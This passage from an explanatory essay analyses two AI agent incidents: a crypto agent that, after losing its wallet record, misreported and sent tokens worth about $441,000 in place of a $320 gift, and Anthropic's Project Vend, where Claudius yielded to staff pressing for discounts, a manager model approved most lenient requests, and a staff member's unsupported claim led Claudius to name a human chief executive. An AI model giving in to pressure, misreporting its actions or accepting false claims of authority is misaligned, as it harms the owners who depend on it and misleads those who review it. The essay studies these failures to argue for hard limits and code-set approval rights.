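Strangers had created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent got into the habit of buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who asked for money online. Then its session crashed, because the name of a tool exceeded a limit of 200 characters. Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash describes what followed:

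1. Pash started a new session, which kept the agent's saved files but lost the working record of its wallet.
2. The agent went through its old conversations and picked up the habit of giving money away, but not the fact that it already held a large number of tokens.
3. A user asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, worth about $320. The agent bought roughly that amount of its own token.
4. It checked the balance only after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, took them all to be the new purchase and sent them.

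The dollar figures overstate what anyone could have spent. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at about $441,000 when they were transferred, but reported that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Publicity then raised the token's price and brought in trading fees, and the agent's wallet later held more than $300,000.

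Pash had told the agent to make no mistakes, but the agent still lacked the missing balance. A fixed cap of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked the payment regardless of the reason for it, as would Robinhood's ban on transferring cryptocurrency. A human reviewer might not have caught the error if the request had described only a $320 gift, because the agent's account of the payment was wrong. The reviewer would have needed to see the number of tokens leaving the wallet and their current value.

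Public transaction records confirm the transfer and the sale, but the explanation comes from Pash alone. People heard about the mistake because it was large and funny, so it doesn't show how often agents make such errors. In both this case and that of AllPath's five spent rules, the system acted on a false record of what it owned or had done.

### A model as manager

In another live case, this one outside trading, one model supervised another's decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of Claude called Claudius, in partnership with the company Andon Labs. Claudius had lost money in an earlier phase, partly because it gave discounts to staff who pressed for them. Anthropic then added a second model, Seymour Cash, as a manager. It set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

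The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The fall in discounts alone therefore greatly overstates how strictly the manager limited concessions to customers.

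The shop became profitable, but Anthropic had also upgraded the models, improved their tools and rewritten their instructions, and staff had grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its manager, Seymour Cash. It attributes many of the manager's blind spots to his having the same underlying model as Claudius. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

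People could also confuse Claudius about who its manager was. During a vote on a name for the new manager, a member of staff claimed, without evidence, to have a whole department's votes. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that a human colleague had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Seymour Cash to the job. In a trading system, code should determine who can approve an order, so that nobody can gain that power by persuading a model.

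A set procedure helped the shop more than its manager, Seymour Cash, did. Claudius had to look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting for it. The quoted prices and waiting times went up but became more realistic. The research gave Claudius new information, while Seymour Cash mostly gave it a second opinion from the same model.
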